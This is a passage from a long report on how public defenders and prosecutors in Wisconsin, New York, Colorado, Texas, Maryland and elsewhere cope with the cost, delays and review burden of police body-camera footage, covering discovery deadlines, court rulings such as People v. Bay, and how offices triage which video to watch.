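Because the prosecutors' links expire, the agency has to keep its own copies. The files for the average Milwaukee misdemeanour took up 7.3 gigabytes and those for the average felony 12.8, or two to three gigabytes per hour of video. The agency expected to keep a misdemeanour's files on a server for at least six months and a felony's for at least a year. The state's Supreme Court requires lawyers to keep a client's file for at least six years after the case closes.

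Server storage for the Milwaukee office cost $1,026 a month in July 2019 and $6,567 a year later. The whole agency's monthly bill rose from $16,979 in July 2019 to $23,440 in October 2020, so Milwaukee accounted for most of the increase. The agency asked for another $1,366,900 a year to meet what it called its current storage needs, nearly five times the roughly $281,000 a year it was then paying. The Legislative Fiscal Bureau suggested that legislators could provide half, since the agency had already absorbed some of the growth.

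Storage is easier to price than review time. Minnesota's public defenders faced the same problem, and budget slides published by the Minnesota House of Representatives estimate their storage bill at $850,000 over three years. The slides show four question marks instead of an estimate for the time lawyers would need to review the video.

### Forty posts requested, five granted

The Wisconsin agency requested $7.6 million for video in the 2021–23 budget, including storage and 40 new posts. Only seven of the posts were for lawyers. The rest were for legal secretaries, paralegals, investigators and client service specialists, who help clients find treatment or housing and prepare recommendations for sentencing.

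The governor's budget bill proposed ten posts, seven of them for lawyers. The posts would cost $818,200 in their second year, but the administration expected to save $636,800 on private lawyers, leaving a net cost of $181,400. A staff lawyer cost the state at least $37.22 an hour in salary and benefits, while most private lawyers charged it $70 an hour.

The savings would appear only if the new lawyers took full caseloads that would otherwise have gone to private lawyers. Existing staff would have as many cases as before, with as much video in them. Their only help would come from three non-lawyer positions, although the agency had asked for 33.

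The cost of video review to the state also depends on who watches the footage. When a private lawyer paid by the hour watches 4.37 hours of footage in a felony case, the state pays about $306. When a staff lawyer watches the same footage, the state pays nothing extra, because the lawyer's caseload stays at 184.5 felonies however much video they contain. The Legislative Fiscal Bureau listed this as a reason to give complex cases with a lot of video to staff. Private lawyers had billed three times as much for a serious felony as for a simple one, yet most serious and simple felonies counted equally towards a staff lawyer's caseload.

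The Legislative Fiscal Bureau gave legislators three other options: all 40 posts at a net cost of $3.9 million over two years, five posts for $186,100, or none. According to the Bureau's *Support and Administrative Staff (Public Defender)* (2023), they chose five, to help with the public defender agency's workload in general. This raised the number of state-funded posts from 609.85 to 614.85.

That 2023 paper has a newer figure for video, from a trial office the Bureau did not name, which had downloaded and reviewed 7,000 hours in four months. The Bureau equated this with a year's work for four people, but because the video arrived in four months, keeping up with it would take about ten. The rate was nearly four times Milwaukee's in 2020, though without the office's name or size it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was growth.

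The governor's next budget bill proposed 50 more posts, almost all for support staff. It apparently added no lasting posts, since the agency still had 614.85 state-funded posts in the Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Public Defender*, a set of papers on the 2025–27 budget. The papers repeated the two-year-old figure of 7,000 hours as an example of a workload that "continues to grow". By then the governor was proposing 52.5 posts, most of them to replace 63 temporary jobs that the federal government had paid for with pandemic relief money and that were due to end in July 2025.

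In January 2026 the agency testified for a bill that would add 18 lawyers and 35 support staff. Cases now "routinely contain hundreds of hours of body camera footage", according to a press release from the Wisconsin State Public Defenders Office (2026). Some cases do, but the agency's earlier Milwaukee count found an average of 4.37 hours per felony, and even rapid growth since then would not make hundreds of hours routine. The agency also reported that 30 lawyers covering 13 counties around Stevens Point shared one paralegal.

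More footage is coming. In November 2026, supervisors in Dane County, which includes the state capital, Madison, backed $3 million for body cameras for sheriff's deputies in 2027 (Lehr, 2026, *Dane County Moves Forward With Body Cams For Sheriff's Deputies*).

### Strain and departures

Police video can also be hard to watch. Defence lawyers have always read about violence, but now they see and hear it, whether their client is being hurt or hurting someone else. For *Violent Videos* (2021), Kimpel, a law professor and former public defender, surveyed 229 current and former public defenders from 40 states and the District of Columbia in late 2018. The survey covered all kinds of eyewitness video, including footage from police and surveillance cameras.

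Fifty-eight per cent of the public defenders surveyed handled such video at least several times a week, usually for an hour or two at a time, and 91 per cent said the amount of digital material was increasing. Nearly 94 per cent considered reviewing it mainly the lawyer's job, which suggests many would hesitate to leave it to a paralegal. About a quarter saw something they considered traumatic at least once a week. One described footage of an 18-year-old lying face down in the snow in his socks, shaking, while officers pointed guns at his head. Other videos showed clients committing violence, and one lawyer said video could make it harder to represent a client objectively.

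The survey included an 18-question screening test for secondary trauma, the distress people can develop from exposure to other people's traumatic experiences. Of the 177 people who answered every question, 86 (48.6 per cent) scored above the level that indicates mild to severe anxiety and depression, and 51 scored above a higher level associated with moderate to severe symptoms.

These results probably do not hold for public defenders in general, because Kimpel sent the survey through informal email networks and lawyers who were already distressed may have been more likely to complete it. The test measures symptoms but not their cause, and public defenders worked with traumatised clients and autopsy photographs long before police wore cameras. Without scores from before the cameras arrived, or from lawyers who watch little video, nobody can say how much the footage contributed to the symptoms.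 The respondents' answers about video were milder. Two-thirds reported a low to moderate adverse effect on their personal lives and a tenth a high or very high one, while about 12 per cent thought it had affected their professional lives for the better. Sixty-three per cent of the lawyers had received no training on either secondary trauma or handling graphic material.

The Associated Press (2019), summarising an article in Norfolk's Virginian-Pilot, reported that the workload was causing some public defenders' offices in Virginia to lose lawyers faster than usual. Other lawyers were asking courts for more time to watch the video, which delayed their cases. The lawyers generally wanted the state to pay for more people to review the footage, rather than wanting less footage.

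Between March 2020 and the start of 2021, 78 people left Wisconsin's public defender agency, which had a staff of about 600, according to CSG Midwest's *Wisconsin boosts pay for public defenders* (2021). The reasons included heavier workloads, jail visits during a pandemic and better jobs elsewhere, and nobody measured the effect of video separately. The state responded with a law allowing higher pay. Five years later, Kevin Smith, a regional manager at the agency, told legislators that each lawyer lost to burnout "compounds an already difficult situation". Video adds to the work each departure creates, because a lawyer who takes over a case may have to watch all of its footage again.

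## Late hand-over in New York, Colorado and Austin

The studies in Virginia and Wisconsin counted video that had already reached a lawyer's office. Lawyers in New York, Colorado and Austin, Texas, have also struggled with an earlier delay, when the police have a recording but the prosecutor or the defence does not. Hiring more lawyers to watch video does little to shorten this delay, because they cannot watch a file that is still on a police server. New York judges can dismiss charges over such delays. In Austin, thousands of cases were waiting for footage in the spring of 2026, and city officials had not decided when a file should count as late.

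### New York's deadline and the speedy-trial clock

Before 2020, New York prosecutors could hold back most of their evidence until just before trial. Bret Taylor, treasurer of the union that represents public defenders in New York City, told New York Focus that prosecutors would drop hundreds of pages on the table shortly before jury selection, and the defence lawyer would "just have to start frantically reading". Most criminal cases end in a plea, so many defendants decided whether to plead guilty before their lawyers had seen the evidence.

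Since January 2020, article 245 of New York's Criminal Procedure Law has required prosecutors to disclose evidence without waiting for the defence to ask. It lists about 20 kinds of material, including electronic recordings. Since an amendment later that year, prosecutors have had 20 days from arraignment (the hearing at which defendants first answer the charges) if the defendant is in jail, and 35 days if not. They can take up to 30 more days if the material is exceptionally voluminous. The law treats anything the police hold as already in the prosecutor's possession. If the recordings total more than ten hours, the law as enacted lets prosecutors hand over the ones they plan to use with a list of the others, and the defence can then ask for the rest.

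Once prosecutors have handed everything over, they file a certificate of compliance stating that they have exercised due diligence, made reasonable inquiries and disclosed all the material they know of. Without a valid certificate, they cannot declare themselves ready for trial.

That matters because an older speedy-trial law gives prosecutors six months to be ready in most felony cases and 90 days for the more serious misdemeanours. The count excludes some periods, such as the time a judge spends deciding a defence motion. If time runs out, the judge must dismiss the charges, and prosecutors cannot bring them again.

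Suppose three officers attend a shoplifting arrest. The prosecutor collects video from two of them, files a certificate on day 50 and declares the case ready. On day 150 the defence lawyer notices that the police report names a third officer. If the judge finds that a diligent prosecutor would have noticed too, the certificate was never valid. The declaration of readiness then had no effect, so the clock did not stop on day 50. The judge must dismiss the case unless at least 60 of the 150 days can be excluded, regardless of what the third officer's camera recorded.

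The certificate concerns handing over footage, and a prosecutor can sign it without watching the video. The constitutional duty to disclose evidence favourable to the accused still applies, but the time limit pressures prosecutors to collect files first and watch them later. Some offices reorganised to handle the collection. Westchester County's prosecutors, for example, set up a Discovery Bureau.

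New York's speedy-trial limit does not apply to homicides, so the state's harshest penalty for missing video is unavailable in the cases that tend to have the most video.

### *People v. Bay*

For almost four years, judges disagreed about how hard a prosecutor had to search for evidence before signing the certificate of compliance. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, settled much of the question in *People v. Bay* (2023). The prosecutors had declared themselves ready without handing over a police report and an emergency call recording, which the defence received only shortly before trial. The court dismissed the charges.

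Under *Bay*, the prosecution has to show what it did to find the missing material before it filed the certificate. Good faith is not enough without diligence, and the defendant does not have to prove that the delay caused harm. The court said the law does not expect a "perfect prosecutor". It told judges to consider the prosecutor's efforts, the volume of material and the complexity of the case, how obvious the gap was, the explanation for it, and how the prosecutor responded after learning of it.

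Neither missing item in *Bay* was video, but the question of how obvious the gap was is fairly easy to answer for much body-camera footage. Police reports usually name the officers who attended, each of whom should have a recording, so a prosecutor can find most gaps by comparing those names with the recordings received. A recording that an officer has tagged with the wrong case number is harder to find. A prosecutor who never learned of it would have a much better argument under *Bay*, but would need some record of the search to make it convincing.

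### Two explanations for the dismissals

In 2025, supporters of changing the law pointed to New York City, where the share of criminal cases ending in dismissal rose from roughly four in ten in 2019 to roughly six in ten in 2023. Such rates come from court records and measure the share of cases finished in a year that ended in dismissal.

Prosecutors blamed the 2020 law. They said judges were dismissing sound cases over minor missing items, such as an officer's paperwork or a duplicate recording, and that their offices were dropping other cases because they could not gather everything in time.

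Defence lawyers replied that prosecutors had always brought many weak cases, and that early disclosure had exposed them. New York Focus describes the kind of case they mean, in which an officer reports seeing a crime but the officer's own camera footage contradicts the report. Under the old rules, the defendant might have pleaded guilty without knowing this. Yung-Mi Lee, then president of the state's association of criminal defence lawyers, said the law guarded against wrongful convictions.

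In February 2016, police in Aurora, Colorado, were looking for a man who had reportedly pointed a gun at a child when an officer fired a Taser into the back of Darsean Kelley, who had his hands up. The officer said that Kelley had dropped his right hand towards his chest. Kelley faced a charge of disorderly conduct. According to Sentinel Colorado, a local newspaper, the American Civil Liberties Union argued in a court motion that the officer's belief was "patently unreasonable", and prosecutors dropped the charge. Kelley later received a settlement of more than $100,000. A police review board had interpreted events differently and cleared the officer, so people still disagreed about what happened despite having a complete video.

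The New York City dismissal rates do not show which of the two explanations is right, because they do not include the reason for each dismissal. The pandemic also closed courtrooms less than three months after the law took effect, and cases went stale for reasons unrelated to discovery. Published rates differ in whether they count adjournments in contemplation of dismissal, a common outcome for minor first offences in which the judge drops the case if the defendant stays out of trouble for some months.

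Counting only the dismissals under the speedy-trial law would help, but it would not show why prosecutors missed the deadline. A prosecutor who watches the video and loses faith in the case may let the deadline pass, while another with a strong case may miss it because a police department was slow. The records would list both as speedy-trial dismissals. Telling them apart would require reading a sample of files and noting what was missing and what the rest of the evidence looked like.

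Both explanations can be true of the same petty case. Before 2020, a person accused of shoplifting might plead guilty to a lesser offence at the first hearing, and the prosecutor would never have to find the video. Now the prosecutor must collect footage from every officer who turned up, and may reasonably decide that the case does not justify the work. The law would have caused that dismissal, which would be weak evidence of whether the accused was guilty.

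### The 2025 amendments

The legislature changed the law in the 2025 state budget, effective that August. The changes did not go as far as prosecutors and Governor Kathy Hochul had first wanted. Automatic disclosure, the certificate and the link to the speedy-trial clock remain.

Judges must now assess a prosecutor's efforts as a whole instead of item by item. They also consider whether the missing material mattered or, for example, only duplicated something the defence already had, and whether the delay interfered with trial preparation. *Bay* did not require a defendant to prove harm, but judges now weigh harm as one factor. In the shoplifting example, a third recording that shows the same few minutes from further away would now be much less likely to get the case dismissed.

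A defence lawyer who believes a certificate is invalid must raise the gap with the prosecutor and generally has 35 days from receiving the certificate to challenge it in court. This addresses a frequent complaint from prosecutors that defence lawyers could notice a missing item early and keep quiet until the prosecution's deadline had passed.

The 35-day deadline also makes the defence lawyer's own backlog a bigger problem, because a lawyer with dozens of open cases has to check each new batch of files soon after it arrives to object in time. Comparing the officers in the report with the files received takes a few minutes. Some gaps, however, show up only when the lawyer watches the footage and sees an officer on a colleague's camera whose own recording is missing from the file.

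### Money for one side

By early 2023 Hochul had given New York's prosecutors $40 million to carry out the discovery law. According to New York Focus, she proposed renewing that money and adding $47 million to hire prosecutors, but no new state money for criminal defence. Public defenders asked the legislature for $127 million to match the prosecutors.

Under a plan that grew out of a lawsuit over poor representation, the defenders had already received hundreds of millions of dollars in state support since 2017 and hired 624 lawyers and 362 support staff. But that money was meant to repair a system that had been short of lawyers for decades, and the discovery law then added to their work.

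Storage was the first problem. When the law took effect, Brooklyn Defender Services, where Lee worked, gave each of its lawyers two terabytes of cloud storage. That holds roughly 1,000 hours of video at about two gigabytes an hour, but the lawyers also had to keep everything else there. It soon proved too little, and the organisation had to find a new system quickly. Many smaller offices, and private lawyers who take appointed cases, could not do the same. Lee said the laws were pointless if defence lawyers could not open the discovery or had no time to review it.

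### Colorado: cameras everywhere and 21 days

Aurora, a large suburb of Denver, was struggling with footage years before Colorado made cameras compulsory. Its city prosecutors made 3,739 requests for body-camera footage in 2014, 4,971 in 2015 and 6,809 in 2016, according to Sentinel Colorado, an increase of 82 per cent in two years. The city then agreed to hire four more prosecutors at $70,261 a year each. With 495 officers wearing cameras, that was one new lawyer for every 124 cameras, or fewer lawyers per camera than under any of the ratios Virginia later debated.

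It is unclear how much video the 6,809 requests covered. Julie Heckman, the deputy city attorney, said a typical case had about 11 recordings. At that rate, prosecutors were handling footage from about 620 cases a year if each request was for one recording, or about 75,000 recordings a year if each request covered a whole case. Police were uploading more than 41,000 recordings a month, so either total is possible. The average of 11 excludes a few extraordinary cases, including a homicide with 159 recordings.

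Sending the footage on was also slow. Aurora's city court did not yet accept electronic files, so the office burned the video onto discs and handed them to defence lawyers in person. The police had one technician for the footage, helped by a patrol officer on temporary loan, and told the city council that they were barely keeping up. The council paid for four more technicians. The state court district that included most of Aurora had switched to electronic files around the time the cameras arrived. A spokeswoman for its district attorney said that reviewing footage had not caused a staffing problem, although storing it had become expensive.

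Durango's prosecutor, Sean Murray, has electronic files but still struggles with discovery. His office depends on three county governments for its money, while the state funds the public defenders. La Plata, the largest of the three, is short of money. "I don't know that the solution is there financially," Murray told The Journal. The Durango police had just renewed a $268,436 contract with Axon that includes software to transcribe and redact footage faster. Justin Bogan, the public defender there, doubted that the volume of video had sped up discovery at all.

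A state law signed in April 2025 created an 11-member task force to study the costs and management of electronic discovery and report by 1 November, according to Plural Policy's bill summary, *Electronic Discovery in Criminal Cases Task Force* (2025). The Journal reported that the task force had concluded the problem could threaten the "functioning of a fair justice system", and that the growing volume of files can make it harder for prosecutors to meet their 21-day deadline.

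Files can also go missing when there is no backlog. Software at the Denver district attorney's office diverted police files whose names contained a forward slash into an error log that prosecutors did not know about and could not open. The Denver Post's *Denver DA failed to disclose police records* reports that the office found this had kept records from the defence in as many as 756 cases since 2022. The fault affected police records in general, and it could divert video files in the same way. Prosecutors in those cases would have believed that they had disclosed everything the police sent.

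### How Colorado judges punish lateness

When prosecutors in Colorado miss a deadline, the judge can order them to hand over the material, postpone the trial, bar the late evidence or make another order that seems just. The state's Supreme Court has told judges to choose the mildest sanction that will work. It has treated dismissal as drastic and best suited to deliberate misconduct or a pattern of neglect.

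In early 2025 Colorado's appeals court upheld an El Paso County judge who had dismissed some of the charges in a case because the prosecutor had repeatedly disclosed evidence late. The district attorney's office objected that the judge had not found an ongoing pattern of significant violations. The appeals court replied that several judges had found failures by the same prosecutor across three cases (Colorado Politics, *El Paso County prosecutor's pattern of violations*, 2025). A New York judge could have dismissed the charges over one failure in one case if the speedy-trial deadline had passed.

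Another panel of the same court reversed the dismissal of a stabbing case because the trial judge should first have let the prosecutors argue against the sanction, according to Law360's *Colo. Panel Says Prosecutors Must Be Heard On Sanctions*. In a third case, a Las Animas County judge barred about 200 pages of bomb squad evidence that prosecutors had turned over six months late. The Colorado Supreme Court agreed in November 2026 to review that decision, which could determine whether the explosives charges go ahead (The Denver Focal's *Colorado Supreme Court Steps Into Las Animas Bomb Case Over Late Evidence* (2026)).

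Lawyers disagree about how much of the lateness is anyone's fault. Jessica Dotter, who runs the Colorado District Attorneys' Council, blames many violations on the amount of new evidence that technology produces and on what she calls an "inhuman workload". Bennett Gershman, a law professor at Pace University in New York who studies prosecutorial misconduct, told The Denver Focal's *Colorado Prosecutor Misconduct* (2026) that he does not accept technology or staffing as an excuse and thinks prosecutors know what they are doing in the cases he sees. Gershman probably hears about the worst cases because he is an expert on misconduct, while Dotter speaks for the prosecutors. A search log for each case, which *Bay* encourages in New York, would do more to settle particular disputes than either general account.

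Colorado also penalises police who fail to record. If an officer doesn't switch on a camera when the law requires it, courts presume that statements the camera should have captured are inadmissible when offered through that officer. Prosecutors can rebut this presumption. The rules on late disclosure mostly have no direct consequences for the police.

### Austin's backlogs

Austin has had this problem at least twice. In 2019, police had yet to send prosecutors footage from more than 2,600 drink-driving stops, with delays of up to ten months. The police had given cameras to more officers without hiring anyone to process the extra video. They had also switched from DVDs that prosecutors collected to an internet connection that turned out to be slow. These details are from an Austin American-Statesman article reprinted in Government Technology's *Austin Faced with Significant DWI Body Cam Backlog*.

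The county hired four temporary workers. The police, who had five full-time posts for the work, added officers who were injured or on light duty and ranked the backlog by the seriousness of the charge and the age of the case. Staff could then keep up with as many as 1,500 new items and clear about 200 old cases a month. At that pace the backlog would have taken 13 months to clear, although an assistant chief hoped to finish in seven.

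That summer the city's auditor also reported that the department had sound arrangements for storing video but no oversight process to ensure that officers properly recorded and uploaded all their evidence (Austin Office of the City Auditor, *Austin Police Department Body-Worn Cameras*, 2019). Staff can see which files are waiting in a queue to be sent, but a recording that an officer never uploaded won't be among them.

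In August 2024, on the Friday before a murder trial was due to start, prosecutors told the judge that they had never received body-camera footage from 21 officers who responded to the shooting. The shooting took place in downtown Austin in March 2021. Because prosecutors did not have the footage, the defence had not received it either. The police and the district attorney's office blamed recent changes to their technology and procedures, according to KTBB's *Austin PD says it ‘restricts’ some evidence from DA, defense* (2024). The department said that it regularly restricts access to evidence, but only internally, and that other agencies get full access once it sends them the files (KVUE's *Austin Police Department faces questions of suppressing evidence, violating state law*). This still leaves a problem when prosecutors do not know that there are files to send.

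The wait came up again in Austin on 6 April 2026, when the police department's chief of staff, the first assistant county attorney and the county's chief public defender, Adeola Ogunkeyede, appeared before the city's Public Safety Commission to discuss how footage gets from the police to the county after an arrest. The commission's *Regular Called Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the presentations but no figures.

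The backlog figures come from Citizen Portal's *Austin officials pressed over backlog of body‑worn camera footage for prosecutions* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting. According to the summary, a police official told the commission that about 4,500 of the district attorney's cases and about 3,900 of the county attorney's were waiting, and that the backlog was shrinking by roughly 1,000 cases a month. The summary gets the day of the week wrong and gives the chief public defender a different first name, so its numbers could also be wrong. If they are right, about 8,400 cases were waiting, and the police would have needed until about December 2026 to clear them.

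The chief public defender told the commission that her lawyers usually request footage within days of taking a case, then wait six to nine months for it. Meanwhile the client has an open criminal case, which can make it harder to find a job or a home. In the summary's wording, "the process has become the punishment". Defendants wait just as long even when the video shows they are innocent.

Much as in 2019, officials said there was more video than the staff could process, and they added that agencies used several older systems with different file formats. The department already kept its body-camera video on Evidence.com in 2019, but it also has footage from cars and other sources. In 2026 it was moving to a single platform from Axon. Prosecutors lent staff to the police unit that sends out evidence and were working with the police to decide which cases should go first, such as those of people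 in jail and those involving violence. The police have cleared a separate backlog in sexual-assault cases, according to another Citizen Portal summary.

The police also said they could produce some footage quickly in response to a subpoena. So at least part of the delay came from the order in which staff handled requests, and a defence lawyer who knows to send a subpoena may get footage sooner than one who only asks.

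Commissioners wanted a limit, such as 30, 60 or 90 days, after which a file would count as overdue. The police and prosecutors preferred limits that varied by type of case and agreed to come back with proposals. The commission's minutes list benchmarks and timelines as a topic for a future meeting. One commissioner suggested dropping or diverting some minor non-violent cases to reduce the backlog, much as New York prosecutors do when a case is not worth the effort of collecting the evidence. Prosecutors answered that state law and office policy require them to review each case individually.

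### Who bears the cost of a late file

Texas sets no deadline in days, but prosecutors must hand over evidence "as soon as practicable" after the defence asks for it. Since 2021, police departments have also had to confirm in writing, when they file a case, that they have given the prosecutor everything that must go to the defence. In *State v. Heath* (2024), the state's highest criminal court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a recording of an emergency call because prosecutors had disclosed it late, even though nobody had shown that they acted in bad faith.

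| | New York | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to hand over | 20 or 35 days, up to 30 more for very large files | Generally 21 days | As soon as practicable after a request |
| What the judge looks at | Whether the prosecutor was diligent and, since 2025, whether the gap mattered | How serious the lapse was and whether it was deliberate or repeated | Whether the prosecutor could have disclosed it sooner |
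| Typical penalty | Dismissal, if the speedy-trial limit has passed | The mildest sanction that works, with dismissal as a last resort | Losing the use of the late evidence |

Judges in all three places can penalize late hand-over without finding bad faith, although bad faith makes a severe penalty more likely in Colorado. The penalty falls on the prosecution, even though much of the delay happens in police departments that prosecutors do not run. Prosecutors can pass some of the pressure on to the police by refusing to file charges until the footage arrives, but that is difficult when the suspect is in jail.

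Austin's rules impose little penalty on police who are slow to hand over video. A judge can punish lateness in a particular case after someone raises it, which lawyers usually do when a trial is near. Most cases end before then. A defendant who waits eight months for the video and then accepts a plea has no trial at which a judge could exclude evidence.

Excluding late video is also a poor remedy when the video helps the defendant, who needs the jury to see it. The defence lawyer would have to ask for a postponement instead, and the defendant would wait longer.

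## Baltimore: how prosecutors choose what to watch

Once the police send their footage, the prosecutor's office has to decide who will watch it and what to watch first. In Baltimore City, the State's Attorney (Maryland's title for an elected chief prosecutor) gave this job to a separate evidence review unit. The Real News, a non-profit news outlet, visited the unit around 2018, after a video appeared to show a Baltimore officer staging a drug find.

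The unit received footage from every arrest and every citation that required a court appearance. Sandra Goldthrope, who explained the unit's work to the reporters, said it had received more than 139,000 videos from about 24,000 cases, or nearly six per case. If the videos averaged just under ten minutes, as police videos did in neighbouring Baltimore County, each case had a little less than an hour of footage on average.

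The staff divided each day's new videos among law clerks and nearly half a dozen lawyers. Each person got six to ten hours of video a day, and sometimes more. They would have had trouble watching all of it, since Virginia's time study allowed prosecutors six and three-quarter hours a day for casework, and reviewers also have to stop to take notes. Baltimore's reviewers may have worked long days, played recordings at higher speed or skipped the quiet stretches. It is therefore safer to treat the six to ten hours as the amount each person was assigned, not the amount they watched. The reporters wrote that the lawyers watched thousands of hours a week, but six lawyers watching ten hours a day would get through only 300 hours in a five-day week.

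### Markers for the trial lawyer

Chelsea Seger, one of the reviewers, marked each point in the video where police arrested or searched someone, or recovered evidence. She also marked important statements by victims and witnesses, and anything an officer said about the grounds for the arrest. The trial lawyer could then go straight to those moments. Reviewers added notes in the video software and the office's case-management system, and sometimes contacted the trial lawyer or that lawyer's supervisor about a problem. The trial lawyer decided what to do about it. The office had separate channels for reporting concerns about the police.

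Markers save the trial lawyer a lot of time, but they also influence what that lawyer sees. Most of the moments on Seger's list help a prosecutor prove a case, and the list has no marker for something that helps the accused. A reviewer who recognised such a moment could put it in a note, but someone who watches the video soon after the arrest may not know that the defendant will later claim to have been across the street, or that a passer-by in the background will matter.

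The reviewers also had to find the videos, which officers were supposed to label with case numbers. Some officers forgot, and the department had only recently started to enforce the rule. Defence lawyers saw little benefit from the unit's speed. Josh Insley, a Baltimore defence lawyer, told the reporters that he often received footage by email the day before trial and then had trouble downloading it.

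### What happened to the unit

The unit survived a change of State's Attorney, but its funding has been unsteady. In its 2021 budget, Baltimore City paid for video review through the office's administration while cutting 13 other posts. Ivan Bates, who took over in 2023, told the city council at his first budget hearing that his prosecutors complained most often about reviewing body-camera video. The unit had not relieved trial lawyers of that work. Bates had asked the governor for $3.5 million to hire more reviewers, according to The Baltimore Banner. The office then had 161 prosecutors for about 40,000 cases a year.

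The *2024–2026 Strategic Plan* (2024) of the Baltimore City State's Attorney's Office still includes an "ERU", presumably the evidence review unit, on its organisation chart. None of the plan's 19 goals concerns body-camera review.

The office spent $1.32 million on body-camera review in the 2024 financial year. The city budgeted $2.36 million for 2025 and $1.96 million for 2026, according to Baltimore City's *Fiscal 2026 Agency Detail* (2026). The 2026 budget also removed funding for ten paralegals because the grant for a camera unit had expired. CBS News' *Baltimore passes $4.6 billion 2026 budget with funding for migrant communities* reports that the city council then provided $400,000 for footage review. That is almost exactly the difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures, but it is unclear whether the council meant to restore the cut or the 2026 figure already included the money.

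The same budget paid for 21 more prosecutors. They can watch video too, but they earn more than paralegals and have trials to prepare. By contrast, when a grant for camera work ended in Montgomery County, in the Washington suburbs, the county's recommended 2027 budget replaced it with about $314,000 of county money for the equivalent of three posts.

### Paralegals who watch everything

A 2021 state law required all Maryland police departments to equip their officers with cameras by 2025, and county prosecutors began hiring. Anne Arundel County, south of Baltimore, planned a unit of eight paralegals and two lawyers. A newspaper article reprinted by Government Technology describes the unit's first months. Staff watch every minute of footage connected with a crime, note what witnesses said, compare the video with the officer's report and redact private details. They can play several officers'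 recordings side by side.

Jessica Daigle, the deputy state's attorney, estimated that an hour of video takes 90 to 120 minutes to analyse and that the office needs one reviewer for every 100 cameras. The article puts the unit's output at 81,057 minutes in five weeks, or about 136 hours a week, but 81,057 minutes over five weeks is 270 hours a week. At Daigle's rate, reviewing 270 hours of video would take at least 405 hours, slightly more than ten people working 40 hours each. The 136-hour figure fits the unit's size much better.

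The county police had recorded 28,197 hours in five months, or about 1,300 hours a week, so the unit was processing somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the footage. It could still claim to watch everything because most police recordings never become part of a criminal case.

Harford County, north-east of Baltimore, started later and set a viewing quota. Before 2023, the State's Attorney's Office regularly sent out footage that nobody had watched or redacted, according to *Harford County State's Attorney Establishes Body Worn Camera Unit* (2023), a statement from the new State's Attorney about what she had inherited. In July 2023 she brought in six technicians, each of whom had to view at least 2,000 minutes a week. At that pace, they would need about 60 weeks to watch the nearly 12,000 hours the office had received in 2022.

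"Viewing" footage can mean different levels of review. Harford's quota of 2,000 minutes is 33 hours of video in a normal working week, and a paralegal in Anne Arundel would need 50 to 67 hours to analyse that much. Harford's technicians may have had less to write down, but they probably could not have checked each recording against the police report as closely.

### Watching on request, and watching the worst cases

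New York's discovery law pushed some prosecutors' offices to hire people to collect footage. Staten Island's district attorney, Michael McMahon, told the city council that about eight people work only on "gathering the body worn camera material, collating it, curating it, and turning it over" (transcript extract in citymeetings.nyc, *Staten Island DA outlines new units, staff retention efforts*, 2025). As he described it, their job is to meet the discovery deadline, and someone else still has to find out what the video shows.

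Westchester County's Discovery Bureau, north of New York City, reviews some footage on request and some automatically. Until 2023 it mostly reviewed footage when a prosecutor asked for help. The office then won a federal grant of $995,935 to add a lawyer and a paralegal and to automatically review cases involving alleged police misconduct (especially force and injuries in custody), felony sex offences and the most serious violent felonies. Paralegals would record the hour, minute and second of each relevant event on an "Event Sheet", according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Optimizing the county of Westchester's current BWC program*. These sheets would serve the same purpose as Baltimore's markers, and the office could also tally them.

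According to the Westchester County District Attorney's Office's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), the bureau processed 21,737 videos, or 11,028 hours, in the first 11 months of 2024. That was 65 per cent more than in 2023. The footage averages about 38 minutes for each of the office's 17,464 prosecutions. "Processed" may include footage that staff catalogued and sent to the defence without watching all of it.

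Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, gives a clearer picture because it counts both the hours of footage received and the hours reviewed. Its staff start with the most serious cases, particularly felony domestic violence. During an early pilot with Portland's police, they reviewed only about 21 per cent of felony footage before deciding whether to charge. The county later said they reviewed nearly all felony footage and about 40 per cent of footage overall. Its hours suggest a somewhat lower overall share, since the office received 3,866 hours in the 2023 financial year and reviewed 1,207, or 31 per cent.

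The next year it received 4,397 hours and reviewed 1,188, according to Multnomah County's *Body Worn Cameras Unit*, a budget document. For 2025, as more police got cameras, the county expected to receive 10,170 hours and review 1,176. Staff reviewed 1,947 hours, according to Multnomah County's *Digital Evidence Management Unit*. If the estimate of hours received was right, the share they reviewed fell to 19 per cent. Reviewing the most serious cases first protects those cases only while staff have time for all of them. After that, the office needs another rule to choose among felonies.

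Research on how agencies handle footage has concentrated on moving and storing it. *Managing Digital Evidence from Body-Worn Cameras* (Uchida, Solomon and colleagues, 2022) draws on phone and Zoom interviews with seven agencies: four police departments, a sheriff's office, and the state attorney's office in Broward County, Florida, which was studied jointly with the Fort Lauderdale police. Its chapters cover how agencies chose their cameras, what their policies required and how files moved inside and outside the agency. A follow-up, *An Examination of Body-Worn Camera Digital Evidence Management (DEM) Strategies* (Terpstra, White and colleagues, 2022), defines its subject as how an agency "manages, stores, and transmits" its data, which does not include watching it. Only one of the seven agencies in the first study was a prosecutor's office, so it is a better guide to why files arrive late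 than to how lawyers should spend their viewing time.

### Rules of triage and what they miss

The table lists common ways to decide which footage to watch first. Some are office policy, and others are shortcuts that lawyers are likely to take when they have little time.

| What to watch first | Where it appears | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The most serious charges | Multnomah, Westchester | Mistaken arrests for minor offences, where the defendant may plead guilty within weeks |
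| Victims and witnesses on screen | Baltimore's markers for statements | Silent events such as a search, and bystanders who left before anyone took their names |
| What the defence asks for | Henrico County, Virginia | Cases whose defence lawyer is too busy to ask |
| What the trial prosecutor asks for | Westchester before its grant | Problems the prosecutor has no reason to suspect |
| The nearest trial date | Offices working from one court date to the next | Cases that end in a plea, and weak cases the office could have dropped months earlier |
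| The arresting officer's camera | Lawyers with several recordings of one incident | Anything that happened behind that officer or before they arrived |

Reviewers who follow the last rule can miss evidence on other officers' cameras, although the arresting officer's recording usually shows the most. Seger showed the reporters a foot chase that ended with police recovering a handgun. The officer had taken off his camera to film exactly where he found it. The suspect had lost a shoe while running, and the arresting officer asked a colleague to fetch it, which a reviewer would see on the colleague's recording. A second recording could just as easily show a colleague disputing where the gun was.

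Ranking by seriousness has the largest blind spot because minor cases are so numerous. An innocent person accused of a misdemeanour has less to lose from a conviction than one accused of murder, but also gets much less of anyone's time. Lawyers on a murder case will probably watch most of the footage whatever the office's rule is. A few minutes spent reviewing footage of a disorderly conduct arrest might change what the prosecutor does, but under this rule the office cuts that review first. Some offices now use software for part of the ranking, which creates other blind spots.

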